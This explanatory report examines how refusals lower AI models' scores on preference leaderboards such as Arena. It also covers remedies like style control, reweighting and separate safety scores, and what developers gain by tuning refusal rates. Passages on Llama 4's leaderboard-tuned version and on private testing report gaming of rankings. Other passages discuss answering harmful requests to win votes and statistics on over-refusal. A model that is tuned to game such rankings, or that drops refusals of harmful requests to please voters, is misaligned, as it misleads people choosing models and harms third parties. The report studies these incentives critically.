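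The study covered 15 models, some with two groups of users. Of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data for a precise estimate, seven showed a clear drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal, and the other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4, the drop shrank from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version to 9.8 for the January 2024 version.

Adjusting for prompts changed some estimates substantially. Users of the open model Koala were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was 3 points and could have been zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner even when the model answers. Arena votes are less vulnerable to this problem because both models respond to the same prompt.

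The effect of a refusal also depended on who was using the model. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic, but by only 2.9 in a sample with many more risky prompts. If votes follow the same pattern, the refusal penalty on a site full of people testing chatbots may not apply to an office or a school.

Users who continue a conversation aren't necessarily satisfied, though. In the risky sample for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of all messages after a refusal were blank, which made the model try again. Of the messages that users did write after a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the original request. A user who gets a good answer, on the other hand, may leave because they have nothing more to ask.

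Kireyev used English conversations from two research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, and many of the models are now old. The results are useful mainly as evidence that reactions to refusals vary widely, so a single penalty would not suit every model and group of users.

### Three explanations for the lost votes

Voters don't give reasons. Someone who votes against a refusal may have wanted help they didn't get, been testing the model's limits, or disagreed with the developer's policy. The reason affects what the votes measure. A lack of help is clearly relevant to a ranking of helpfulness, but a ranking that rewards models for giving in to people who test their limits may be of little use to a bank choosing a model.

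The best evidence that people simply want an answer comes from an experiment without any ethical refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct, some were false, and in most groups a few were refusals. Participants gave unexplained refusals an average satisfaction score of about 1.2 out of 5. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

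Those questions gave participants no limits to test and no moral policy to dislike, so the lack of an answer was enough to produce a large penalty. Explaining the refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 when 2 of the 18 responses were refusals, but had no clear effect when 4 were. Nahar and colleagues also found that occasional refusals did not lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate.

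On Arena, though, ethical refusals lose about 16 points more than technical ones in Pasch's regression. Voters may be angry at the policy, but the gap could also come from how good the other model's response was. When one model declines to write an edgy joke, the other may write a good one, whereas if one can't look up today's gold price, the other probably can't either.

Some users clearly push against limits, as the repeated requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo show, but Kireyev leaves open whether they were testing the model or just badly wanted an answer. Arena could investigate this with the votes it now collects from ordinary one-model chats. If testers cause much of the penalty for refusing, it should be smaller in those chats than in conversations visitors started to compare models. The comparison would need to use similar prompts. It would also need to treat ties the same way in both groups,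 because votes from the one-model chats include none.

If voters object to the policy, they should penalize refusals of harmless requests much more than refusals of harmful ones. Pasch's win rates differ in that direction (7% for unflagged prompts and 11% for flagged ones), but the gap is small, and opponents' refusals may explain it. Zheng and colleagues found that participants' views of what was ethically appropriate depended strongly on how the model had responded. This makes it harder to argue that people arrive with a fixed view of the right policy and vote accordingly.

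A better test would ask people who did not write the prompts whether a model should answer them, before showing them any responses. If refusals lost just as often on prompts where these people favoured refusing as on the others, disagreement with the refusal policy would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could also pair the same good answer with a refusal in some votes and with a polite but useless answer in others. If both lost equally often, the lack of help would be enough to explain the penalty for refusing. Asking voters for their reasons in an optional question after the vote would be cheaper, but they may not report their motives accurately.

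The lack of help is currently the best-supported explanation and probably accounts for most of the penalty. There is much less evidence for the other two, and their importance may vary a lot between prompts.

### Harm to people who don't vote

Even voters with a good reason to dislike a refusal are judging only how an answer would benefit them, and the refusal may protect someone else. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to find a person's home address from a photograph. Each values the answer at 1 unit, but one of them uses it to stalk somebody, who loses 5,000 units. All 1,000 would vote for the answer, although it does 4,000 units more harm than good. The victim has no vote, and collecting more votes from people who ask such questions would not change the result.

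The numbers are invented, but the interests do differ. Participants in the refusal-style experiment preferred full answers even when they were assigned a malicious motive. Pasch points out that refusals may also protect children or meet legal obligations, which an adult visitor comparing two chatbots has little reason to consider.

The risk of harm to third parties doesn't justify every refusal. Most of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data responded to prompts that the content filter had not flagged, and many may have protected nobody. Finding out which refusals prevent harm requires a separate evaluation of the prompts and responses, in which judges who know the relevant risks and did not ask for the answer themselves assess what people could do with it and whom it could harm.

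## Correcting the ranking or reporting it separately

If tests show that a category of prompts reorders the models, a leaderboard's operator can delete the votes on those prompts, adjust for whatever influences those votes, change their weight, or report them in a separate table. Each remedy produces a different ranking from the same data and rests on an assumption that the operator can't test with the votes alone.

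### Removing the category

The simplest remedy is to label the prompts, delete the votes in the category and refit the ranking. This works well when the prompts never belonged in the ranking. In August 2025, a new image generator from Google brought many visitors to Arena who asked for pictures in its vision section, where some conversations had image output switched off. Arena used a language model to find these requests and removed them from the vision ranking. Few people would want that ranking to depend on how well a model explains that it can't generate images.

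Refusal-triggering prompts are different because people send them and care how the model responds. Deleting them gives a ranking for ordinary prompts, which is useful if it is labeled that way. The prompts to delete have to be identified from their text, because deleting votes in which a model refused would reward refusing.

The label also has to be accurate. In the example of models A and B, where 10% of prompts trigger refusals, A leads by 10 points on all votes and by 35 on votes from ordinary prompts. If the labeller caught only 70% of the refusal-triggering prompts, removing those would leave A with a lead of 27 points.

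Deleting the category is a choice of prompt mix, because it gives the category a weight of zero. An operator who thinks of this as cleaning the data may not notice the choice, and readers can't tell from the resulting ranking that A declines any prompts.

### How style control works

A covariate is an extra term in the ranking formula that accounts for some influence on the votes, so the affected votes don't have to be removed. The best-known example on a leaderboard is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced in 2024. Many users were puzzled that the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers.

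Its formula adds four features of the two answers to the Bradley–Terry fit: length in tokens and the number of headers, bold passages and lists.

log-odds that left beats right = s_left − s_right + g_1·z_1 + g_2·z_2 + g_3·z_3 + g_4·z_4

Each z compares the two answers on one feature. LMSYS divides the difference by the sum and then normalizes the result. Before normalization, a difference of 20 tokens gives about 0.02 (20/1,020) for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 40 and 20. The fit estimates the g values together with the strengths.

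| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If z is measured in standard deviations, as "normalize" usually implies, an answer one standard deviation longer gains 0.249 in log-odds, or 43 Elo points. Lists add only 5 points when the fit includes length and 19 when it doesn't. Long answers tend to have more lists, so a fit that leaves out length attributes some of length's effect to lists.

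The adjustment moved some well-known models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

According to the announcement, Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and went from fourth to third on hard prompts. How far a model moves depends on the g values and on how much its answers differ from its opponents'. Length has by far the largest g, yet Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, presumably because its answers had little formatting for their length.

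Arena still uses style control, and its May 2026 corrections for position and company use the same method. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended it to the emotional tone of answers. But one set of g values may not suit every kind of prompt. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it kept the search leaderboard on the plain Bradley–Terry model while it studied why.

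### Scale's controls and the problem of loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard with similar controls. Showdown collects its votes inside a chat application, where it occasionally has users compare the next answer from the model they are already talking to with an answer from another model. Its baseline formula therefore has a term for the model already in the conversation, along with a fixed intercept. The controls add terms for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements (such as headings, bold text and lists) and loading time.

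Length made a big difference here too. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often returned text without Markdown, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for formatting alone, but was ninth again with all three controls.

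The odd result is the one for loading time, where users preferred the slower answer. Scale suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. One obvious candidate is that models that think for longer sometimes give better answers. Controlling for loading time alone dropped the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. The formula makes the same adjustment whether the wait fooled users, in which case it corrects a bias, or the extra thinking improved the answers, in which case it takes away votes that the model earned.

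### Differences between models and within them

A feature can correlate with winning only because better models tend to have it. Suppose the strongest models on a site write long sentences and the weakest write short ones. Answers with long sentences will win most votes even if no voter cares about sentence length. Estimating a separate strength for each model removes this effect. The covariate's coefficient then depends on whether a model does better than usual when its sentences are longer than usual relative to its opponent's.

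The French study *What Wins a Vote?* measured how much this matters, using 127,092 votes on 116 models. The figures are the increase in the odds of winning when the two answers differ by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Ignoring which model wrote the answer | Allowing for each model's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +32.3% | +16.8% |

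Nearly all the link between sentence length and winning came from differences between models. A developer who saw only the first column might train a model to write longer sentences and gain almost nothing. The researchers warn that even the second column doesn't measure the effect of changing a model's style, because a model's answers also vary with the difficulty of the prompt and with whether they are correct or refuse.

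Adjusting for which model wrote the response had the opposite effect for refusals, increasing Pasch's estimate of the penalty for an ethical refusal. An analyst who skips this step can therefore overestimate or underestimate a covariate's effect.

The French arena, which switches style control on by default, also shows how much a covariate can change a ranking. On its live leaderboard of 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Whether the new order matches someone's expectation that GPT-5.3 would win is a poor test of the method. When the researchers compared their own rankings with seven capability benchmarks, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with each benchmark than the raw ranking did, though none of the differences was statistically clear. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings side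 by side, which is sensible because nobody has shown that either is more accurate.

### Why refusal makes a poor covariate

LMSYS suggested using words associated with refusal as another style feature. This would add a term r × (R_left − R_right) to the formula, where R is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. In the two-model example, if A declines every refusal-triggering prompt and B answers them all, the fitted value of r is −276 Elo points and A leads by 35. A has the same lead on ordinary prompts alone, so the adjusted score is the same as if the operator had deleted the category.

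The problem is that A's score no longer depends on how often it refuses. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its rivals until its developer makes it decline half of all requests, including harmless ones such as requests for soup recipes. With the same r, it would win about 17% of the votes on those requests against a rival that answered. Its pooled score would fall by about 119 points, and users would find it much worse. Its adjusted score would not change, because the formula would attribute all those losses to the refusals.

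A covariate is suitable for adjusting for an influence that the score isn't meant to measure. The side of the screen on which an answer appears is a clear case, because the model doesn't control it. Length and formatting are harder to classify, because a long answer may be padded or complete. Refusing is the model's own behaviour, and for many users it is the most important thing the model does with a sensitive request. A score adjusted for refusals measures only how good a model's answers are when it gives them, which might be useful to someone who plans to screen requests before they reach the model but would mislead people as a general score.

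Ordinary style control already removes part of the refusal penalty as a side effect of adjusting for length. A 50-token refusal against a 450-token answer gives a length comparison of −400/500, or −0.8. If that is two standard deviations from equal length, the 2024 formula would attribute about 87 Elo points of the expected loss to brevity and raise the refusing model's estimated strength to compensate. The true figure depends on how much answer lengths vary. Pasch still found a large penalty after adjusting for length, so style control can't be removing all of it. Even so, a comparison of refusal effects should start from the raw ranking.

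### Reweighting to a target mix

Reweighting keeps every vote and changes how much each category counts. The operator chooses a weight w_c for each category c, with the weights adding up to 1, fits each model's strength s_ic in each category, and combines them:

score_i = Σ w_c s_ic

The strengths need a common zero point, such as the average strength of the same set of models in every category. An operator who wants to predict the share of votes a model will win should average win rates instead of strengths, as Frick and colleagues did.

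Giving a rare category more weight makes the result noisier. Suppose two evenly matched models have 10,000 votes between them, of which 300 are on refusal-triggering prompts, and the target share is 20% instead of the actual 3%. Reweighting increases the margin of error on the gap between them from about ±7 points to ±10, about what 5,000 votes would give without reweighting. Reweighting cannot correct for a category that has no votes.

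Reweighting also assumes that the target population would vote the same way within each category. A hospital and Arena may both receive questions about drug doses, but a nurse at the hospital may want a different answer from an Arena visitor testing a chatbot. Changing the weight of such questions doesn't change who voted on them. Arena's existing reweighting corrects only for how often it samples each model, not for the mix of prompts.

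Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, publishes the weights for its benchmark-based ranking. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, released in October, gives 25% each to office-type knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. It reserves 5% of the total for how well a model avoids making up answers, so declining to answer has an explicit value. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57, a gap that a 4-point difference in one of the four areas could produce. Readers who care mostly about coding can see that these weights don't suit them, which they couldn't tell from a pooled ranking.

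### Ratings that resist repeated prompts

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing weights by making a ranking insensitive to how often each prompt appears. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, a second (the "king") chooses an AI model, and a third (the "rebel") chooses a model to beat the king's. The king and the rebel each score when their own model gives the better answer. The prompt player scores when the two answers differ clearly in quality, whichever is better.

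The researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it. The rating depends on which prompts the prompt player uses at the equilibrium, and copying a prompt doesn't give that player any new options.

Games often have several equilibria, though, and the usual way of choosing one lets the copies influence the result again. It starts by spreading the probability evenly over all the options, so with two distinct prompts and nine extra copies of the second, the second prompt would get 10/11 of the probability. Liu and colleagues devised a measure of spread that recognizes copies, so each distinct prompt gets half, and the second prompt shares its half with its copies.

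Liu and colleagues tested the method on 500 difficult Arena prompts and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which that model did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped a long way with 250 added prompts, but the new system still ranked it first with 500. They acknowledge that using the top-ranked model as the judge is awkward, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two methods much, because both used the same judgments.

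The guarantee covers exact copies. Rankings changed gradually with near-copies, which are far more common on a real site. The method also needs a judgment for every pair of models on every prompt, whereas most Arena prompts get one vote. The researchers say it can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but that scaling further would be difficult.

Refusals raise a more basic problem. The prompt player gains from prompts that separate the models, and a request that one model declines and another answers separates them very well. The equilibrium could therefore give such prompts far more weight than their share of the traffic. So the method does have a target mix of prompts, but the rules of the game set it instead of the visitors or the operator. That might suit a search for models' weaknesses, but it's an odd way to predict what users will like, because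 it matters to that prediction if a thousand people want help with a cover letter and only one wants help with a sonnet. Liu and colleagues themselves note that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory.

### Whose prompts should count

Every remedy so far requires someone to decide what the prompt mix should be. One view is that nobody should do this, because visitors have already set the mix by choosing their own prompts. On this view, an analyst who gives refusals less weight replaces thousands of people's actual requests with one person's idea of what they should have asked. If visitors often send requests that models decline, then declining them is a common way to disappoint users, and a ranking of user preference should reflect it. Arena takes roughly this position, and describes its community as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday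 users.

Critics of this view can argue that those visitors may test a chatbot's limits more than ordinary users do. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes the site as having a large community of model enthusiasts. Critics can also argue that refusing well is a separate quality, which the person whose request was refused is badly placed to judge.

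Showdown's figures make it hard to treat any one site's traffic as a measure of what users want. Coding makes up 12.4% of its prompts, against 26% in the July 2025 Arena data, although the two sites define the category differently. Scale presents its traffic as natural use, and about 60% of its voters have taken part in three comparisons or fewer. But 89% of them have a college degree and their median age is 31, so they aren't a cross-section of the public. Both companies can truthfully say that real people sent their prompts, but the two mixes would still produce different rankings if the models' strengths differ by category.

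More votes would make the ranking for each mix of prompts more precise, but they wouldn't show which mix is right. Statistics can help once someone has specified what the ranking is for. For example, a bank can sample its own chat logs, find that 1% of requests trigger refusals, and give such requests a 1% share of the mix.

Even then, the bank may not want each prompt to count equally. A homework service might get only one message in a thousand from a child in danger, but its operators might still care more about the answer to that message than about the next fifty on fractions. How much more depends on their judgment of what the service is for. The case for leaving Arena's mix of prompts alone is therefore strong if the ranking is meant to show its visitors' preferences, but much weaker if it is meant as a general guide to which model is best.

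### Separate rankings and a separate score for refusals

An operator can avoid part of this dispute by publishing a ranking for each category and letting readers choose. Arena does this for subjects, occupations and difficulty, and in February 2026 it split its web-development table into one for single-page sites and one for larger applications. Separate rankings work only if readers know which category matches their needs and each category has enough votes. The operator must also still choose which table goes at the top of the page, and most readers probably won't look at any other.

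A separate table of votes for refusals would mainly put the models that refused least at the top, because voters dislike most refusals. A model that helped with everything, including serious crimes, could come first. The table would be useful to researchers studying voters, but buyers couldn't use it to find out which models refuse well.

A separate score needs its own standard of what is right. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one such score, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. The index uses five sets of tests to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, then averages the two rates with more weight on the first. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first rate and zero on the second.

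The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with refusals counting for two-thirds. A model with 90% on both measures would score 90. One that refused everything would score 67 and beat a permissive model that refused 20% of harmful requests and answered every harmless one, which would score 47. With equal weights, the permissive model would win by 60 to 50. Averaging also hides the type of error. With equal weights, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 55% of harmless ones ties with a model that refuses 55% and answers 95%, although a hospital and a children's charity might choose differently between them. Anyone using a score like this should look at both rates.

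Artificial Analysis limits the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns, which its industry partners helped identify. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. These limits make the score easier to defend, but they also exclude many of the refusals that voters and developers argue about.

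The index also tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without added safety filters, which is how a determined person could reach each of them. Results for closed models can therefore include the effects of filters outside the model, so the index compares products more fairly than it compares the models themselves.

Reporting refusals this way does not change the preference ranking. A cautious model still loses votes, as it should if the ranking describes what voters prefer. The second score lets readers see whether its caution was appropriate.

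### Showing the range of ranks

When people can't agree on one mix of prompts but can agree on limits, the operator can publish each model's best and worst rank within those limits. Suppose everyone accepts that refusal-triggering prompts should make up 1% to 10% of the total. The table uses invented strengths for four models, and each model's score is the average of its strengths.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Refusal-triggering prompts | Score at 1% | Score at 5% | Score at 10% | Range of ranks |
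|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +40 | −150 | 38.1 | 30.5 | 21.0 | 1–3 |
| Q | +30 | +50 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 1–2 |
| R | +24 | +20 | 24.0 | 23.8 | 23.6 | 2–3 |
| S | +5 | +90 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 13.5 | 4 |

Q overtakes P when the share reaches 4.8%, and R overtakes P at 8.6%. Readers can see that S is fourth and that P's first place depends on the share without deciding which share is right.

Checking only the two ends of the range can miss a model's best rank, since the model might pass one rival at 3% and fall behind another at 7%. With one category, the operator can calculate every point where two models swap ranks. With many categories, it can try several thousand random mixes within the limits.

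Arena's published rank spread reflects only sampling error, so a range of ranks across different category mixes would need to include sampling error too. One way to do this is to resample the votes many times and repeat the whole calculation for each sample. The ranges will often be wide, and if the agreed limits on each category's share are too loose, nearly every model near the top could be first and readers will ignore the table. Choosing the limits is still a judgment, but people who would never agree that a category's share should be exactly 3% may agree that 40% is far too high.

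### Matching the remedy to the test result

| What the tests show | What to do |
|---|---|
| The category's ranking differs from the rest by no more than chance would explain | Leave the ranking alone and state how large a difference the test could have missed |
| Gaps between models shrink or stretch, but their order stays the same | Keep the votes; publish a category ranking if readers need one |
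| The prompts fall outside the ranking's purpose, such as image requests to text models | Remove them using labels on the prompts |
| Many votes come from copies of a few prompts | Cap the copies |
| Something outside the models' control sways votes, such as position on the screen | Add a covariate and publish the raw ranking beside the adjusted one |
| The order changes by category, and the ranking has a stated purpose with a known mix | Reweight to that mix and publish the weights |
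| The order changes by category, and people disagree about the mix | Publish category rankings and the range of ranks |
| A second trait tracks how often models refuse | Keep refusals in the preference ranking and report separate rates for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |

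## What developers gain by tuning to the prompt mix

Developers control how often their models refuse, although a leaderboard's operator decides how to count votes on refusals. If refusing loses votes, a developer can raise a model's rank by making it refuse less, without otherwise improving it.

### The size of the reward

Suppose 5% of votes come from refusal-triggering prompts, and a model that declines them wins 20% of those votes. If its developer trains it to answer and it then wins 50% of them, its overall win rate rises by 1.5 percentage points (5% of 30). For a model that wins about half its votes, that is worth about 10 Elo points. These inputs are illustrative. Arena doesn't publish the share of prompts that trigger refusals, but the 30-point rise is close to the penalty Pasch measured in older votes.

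The gain is proportional to both inputs. The table gives it in Elo points.

| Share of votes | Win rate there rises by 10 points | By 20 points | By 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 3% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 |

These figures assume a model that wins about half its votes. A model that already wins 70% would gain nearly 13 rating points from the same rise of 1.5 percentage points in its win rate.

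A 10-point gain is large at the top of the table. On Arena's (2026) text leaderboard dated 22 November, the first model scored 1527, the second 1520 and the tenth 1501, with places three to ten within 11 points. Ten more points would have moved the tenth model up to fifth, or the second up to first. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of Arena's tables, gives margins of error between ±3 and ±10 points for these ten scores. The gain would therefore be clear for models with many votes but could fall within the margin of error for the newest ones. In early September, according to IT之家, the top ten models were even closer, within 15 points.

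杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reports that first place changed hands twice that autumn. Gemini 4 Argon took it from Claude Opus 5.5 at the start of October with a debut score 16 points higher. Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took it with a score of 1528, only 3 points above Argon's debut score. Ten points from refusals could have prevented the second change but not the first.

The reward for answering a prompt instead of refusing it doesn't depend on what rivals do. Suppose a refusal wins 20% of votes against an answer, while two refusals or two answers split the votes evenly. Switching from refusing to answering then raises a model's win rate from 20% to 50% against a rival that answers, and from 50% to 80% against one that refuses. The gain is 30 points either way, so a developer who cares only about rank should always have the model answer. But if every developer does so,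 no model refuses any more, the gains cancel, and the ranking returns to where it started.

Developers can also gain 10 points in other ways. Arena (2026) classified about a third of the votes in its November text ranking as software and IT, so raising a model's win rate in that category by 4.5 percentage points would add as many points as the whole change on refusals. Making a model better at software is probably harder than making it refuse less, but it's also more useful.

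### Different changes, same reward

The developer in the example could win those votes in several ways. Suppose half of the prompts that trigger refusals are harmless requests that only look dangerous, and the other half are seriously harmful.

| Change | Share of votes affected | Win rate there | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the harmless half | 2.5% | 20% to 50% | 5 points |
| Answer the harmful half | 2.5% | 20% to 50% | 5 points |
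| Decline everything, but more politely | 5% | 20% to 35% | 5 points |

The first change is a real improvement for users. The second may please the person who asked while harming someone else. The third makes the experience more pleasant and may give users safer information, but they still don't get what they asked for. Partial compliance could earn votes in the same way.

All three models gain 5 points, so the ranking doesn't show which developer made which change. Finding out requires running the old and new versions on harmful and harmless requests and recording how each one responds. If voters preferred refusals of harmful requests, the second change would lose votes and the ranking alone would separate the cases, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that.

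An AI judge can reverse the incentive. If refusals won 60% of its votes on these prompts, a model that switched to answering and won 50% would lose about 3.5 Elo points, so its developer would do better to make it refuse more. This would happen only on some prompts, but tuning a model against an AI-judged ranking may push it toward caution on the same prompts where human votes would push it toward compliance.

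### What training on Arena data does

Tuning to the prompt mix works only if this month's prompts resemble next month's. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) checked this with about 197,000 single-turn conversations that the site had sent to models from Cohere, where several of them worked. Of the December 2024 prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. The traffic changes a lot over longer periods, so recent data is especially valuable. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

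Some developers get much more Arena data than others. A company that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt Arena sends to that model, including the ones the model declines, so it could easily work out how often its model refuses Arena visitors. A developer whose model runs on somebody else's servers often has to ask for the data and gets only 20% of it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%.

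One experiment measured the value of Arena data by fine-tuning three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. Each copy then answered Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The copies were also tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

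| Training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, a gain of about 204 Elo points against this one opponent. The first 30% of Arena data accounted for 154 of those points. MMLU scores fell slightly.

Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena, which is possible, but the MMLU result is weak evidence for it. Multiple-choice questions about chemistry or law don't measure how well a model answers open questions, so a model that had become a better assistant for everyone could produce the same figures. A fairer test would use open-ended prompts from outside Arena, such as a company's support chats. The experiment also compared only overall scores, so it can't show whether the tuned models gained anything by refusing less.

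### Private testing and Arena's reply

The same paper reported that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on the site under made-up names and publish only the one that scored best. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Including the vision leaderboard raised Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic labs.

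In the researchers' own test, two identical copies of a small Cohere vision model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere vision model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. The table sets out its main objections.

| What Singh and colleagues claimed | LMArena's reply | How well the reply holds up |
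|---|---|---|
| Fully open-source models got about 9% of the data | Open models account for 40.9% if models such as Llama and Gemma count | The paper's figures for open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about labels |
| Large companies got preferential access to private testing | Any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and Cohere tested nine in early 2025 | This answers the charge about the rules, but not the charge that few developers knew about them |
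| The testing policy was unstated | LMArena published it in March 2024 | LMArena also promised to state explicitly that several versions are allowed, so the old wording was probably unclear |
| Identical models got different scores | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise | Correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise |
| Testing many versions can add 100 points | That figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | Mostly correct, if the versions are equally good |
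| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | Arena-Hard has fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it isn't Chatbot Arena | Correct; the gain in real votes is unknown |

LMArena added that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the largest companies often have several of these models.

LMArena's objection to the simulation is a good one. The paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena's own figure of 11 points is about what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of roughly 5 or 6 points, and the highest score among 50 equally good versions will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, which is 11 to 14 points.

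The bias from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If the 3,000 test votes stay in the score, another 3,000 will cut the average bias from 11 points to 5.5. LMArena also promised that if a developer has tested more than 10 versions at once, it will mark the model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes. By the same arithmetic, 6.6 of the 11 points would remain when the label was removed, which is nearly the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

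A version that Arena's voters really do prefer will keep its lead however many votes it gets. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, and often it will be one. But a version may also do better because it refuses less. A company that tests twenty versions and releases the highest scorer could end up with a less cautious model even if nobody there discussed refusals. This is the most plausible way for a leaderboard to change refusal behaviour, and it would leave very little evidence of intent.

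### The Llama 4 case

Meta provides the clearest example of a developer tuning a model to a preference ranking. When it launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its head of generative AI said in a post quoted by Willison that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. Meta released a different version for download.

LMArena responded to visitors' questions with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy didn't match what LMArena expected from developers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, arranged to test the downloadable version, and said it was updating its rules.

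In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview from the same month, the podcaster Patel pointed out that the released Maverick ranked only 35th. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered that it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He also said that optimizing too much for such benchmarks had "led us astray", because it hadn't produced the best product or the most usage in Meta's own assistant. He had an obvious motive to play down a ranking where his model did badly, but this is a developer's own account of how easily a company can tune for rank, and it fits LMArena's description.

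Neither statement explains what the tuning changed. It could have been length, tone, formatting, refusals or all of them.

EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions* reports that, by Meta's figures, Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social issues, compared with 7% before. Meta presented this as a way to reduce political bias, and it seems unlikely that the company did it to raise the model's Arena ranking. Prompts about political and historical disputes made up about 0.85% of the Arena data that Jung and colleagues sorted. If those prompts are a fair stand-in for the questions Meta measured, answering another 5% of them, with a 30-point rise in win rate each time, would gain less than a tenth of an Elo point.

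### What nobody has shown

A search found no direct evidence that any developer made a model refuse less often in order to climb a preference ranking. It's still reasonable to suspect that some have, since refusals lose votes and at least one large company tuned a model to please Arena's voters.

A general fall in refusal rates wouldn't prove that developers are tuning to the prompt mix, because they have many other reasons to cut needless refusals, such as complaints from paying customers.

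Comparing the version of a model that competed on a leaderboard with the version released to the public would give better evidence. If the two were otherwise similar but the leaderboard version refused much less on the same prompts, that would be hard to explain without deliberate tuning. Someone could partly do this for Llama 4 today by giving the downloadable Maverick the prompts from LMArena's published battles and comparing its refusals with the experimental version's. But if 3% of the roughly 2,000 prompts trigger refusals, that leaves only about 60, enough to reveal only a large difference.

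Private versions would be even more informative, because a developer that tested 27 of them could plot each one's refusal rate against its score. Outsiders can't do this because the site publishes results only for publicly available models.

### The money behind the ranking

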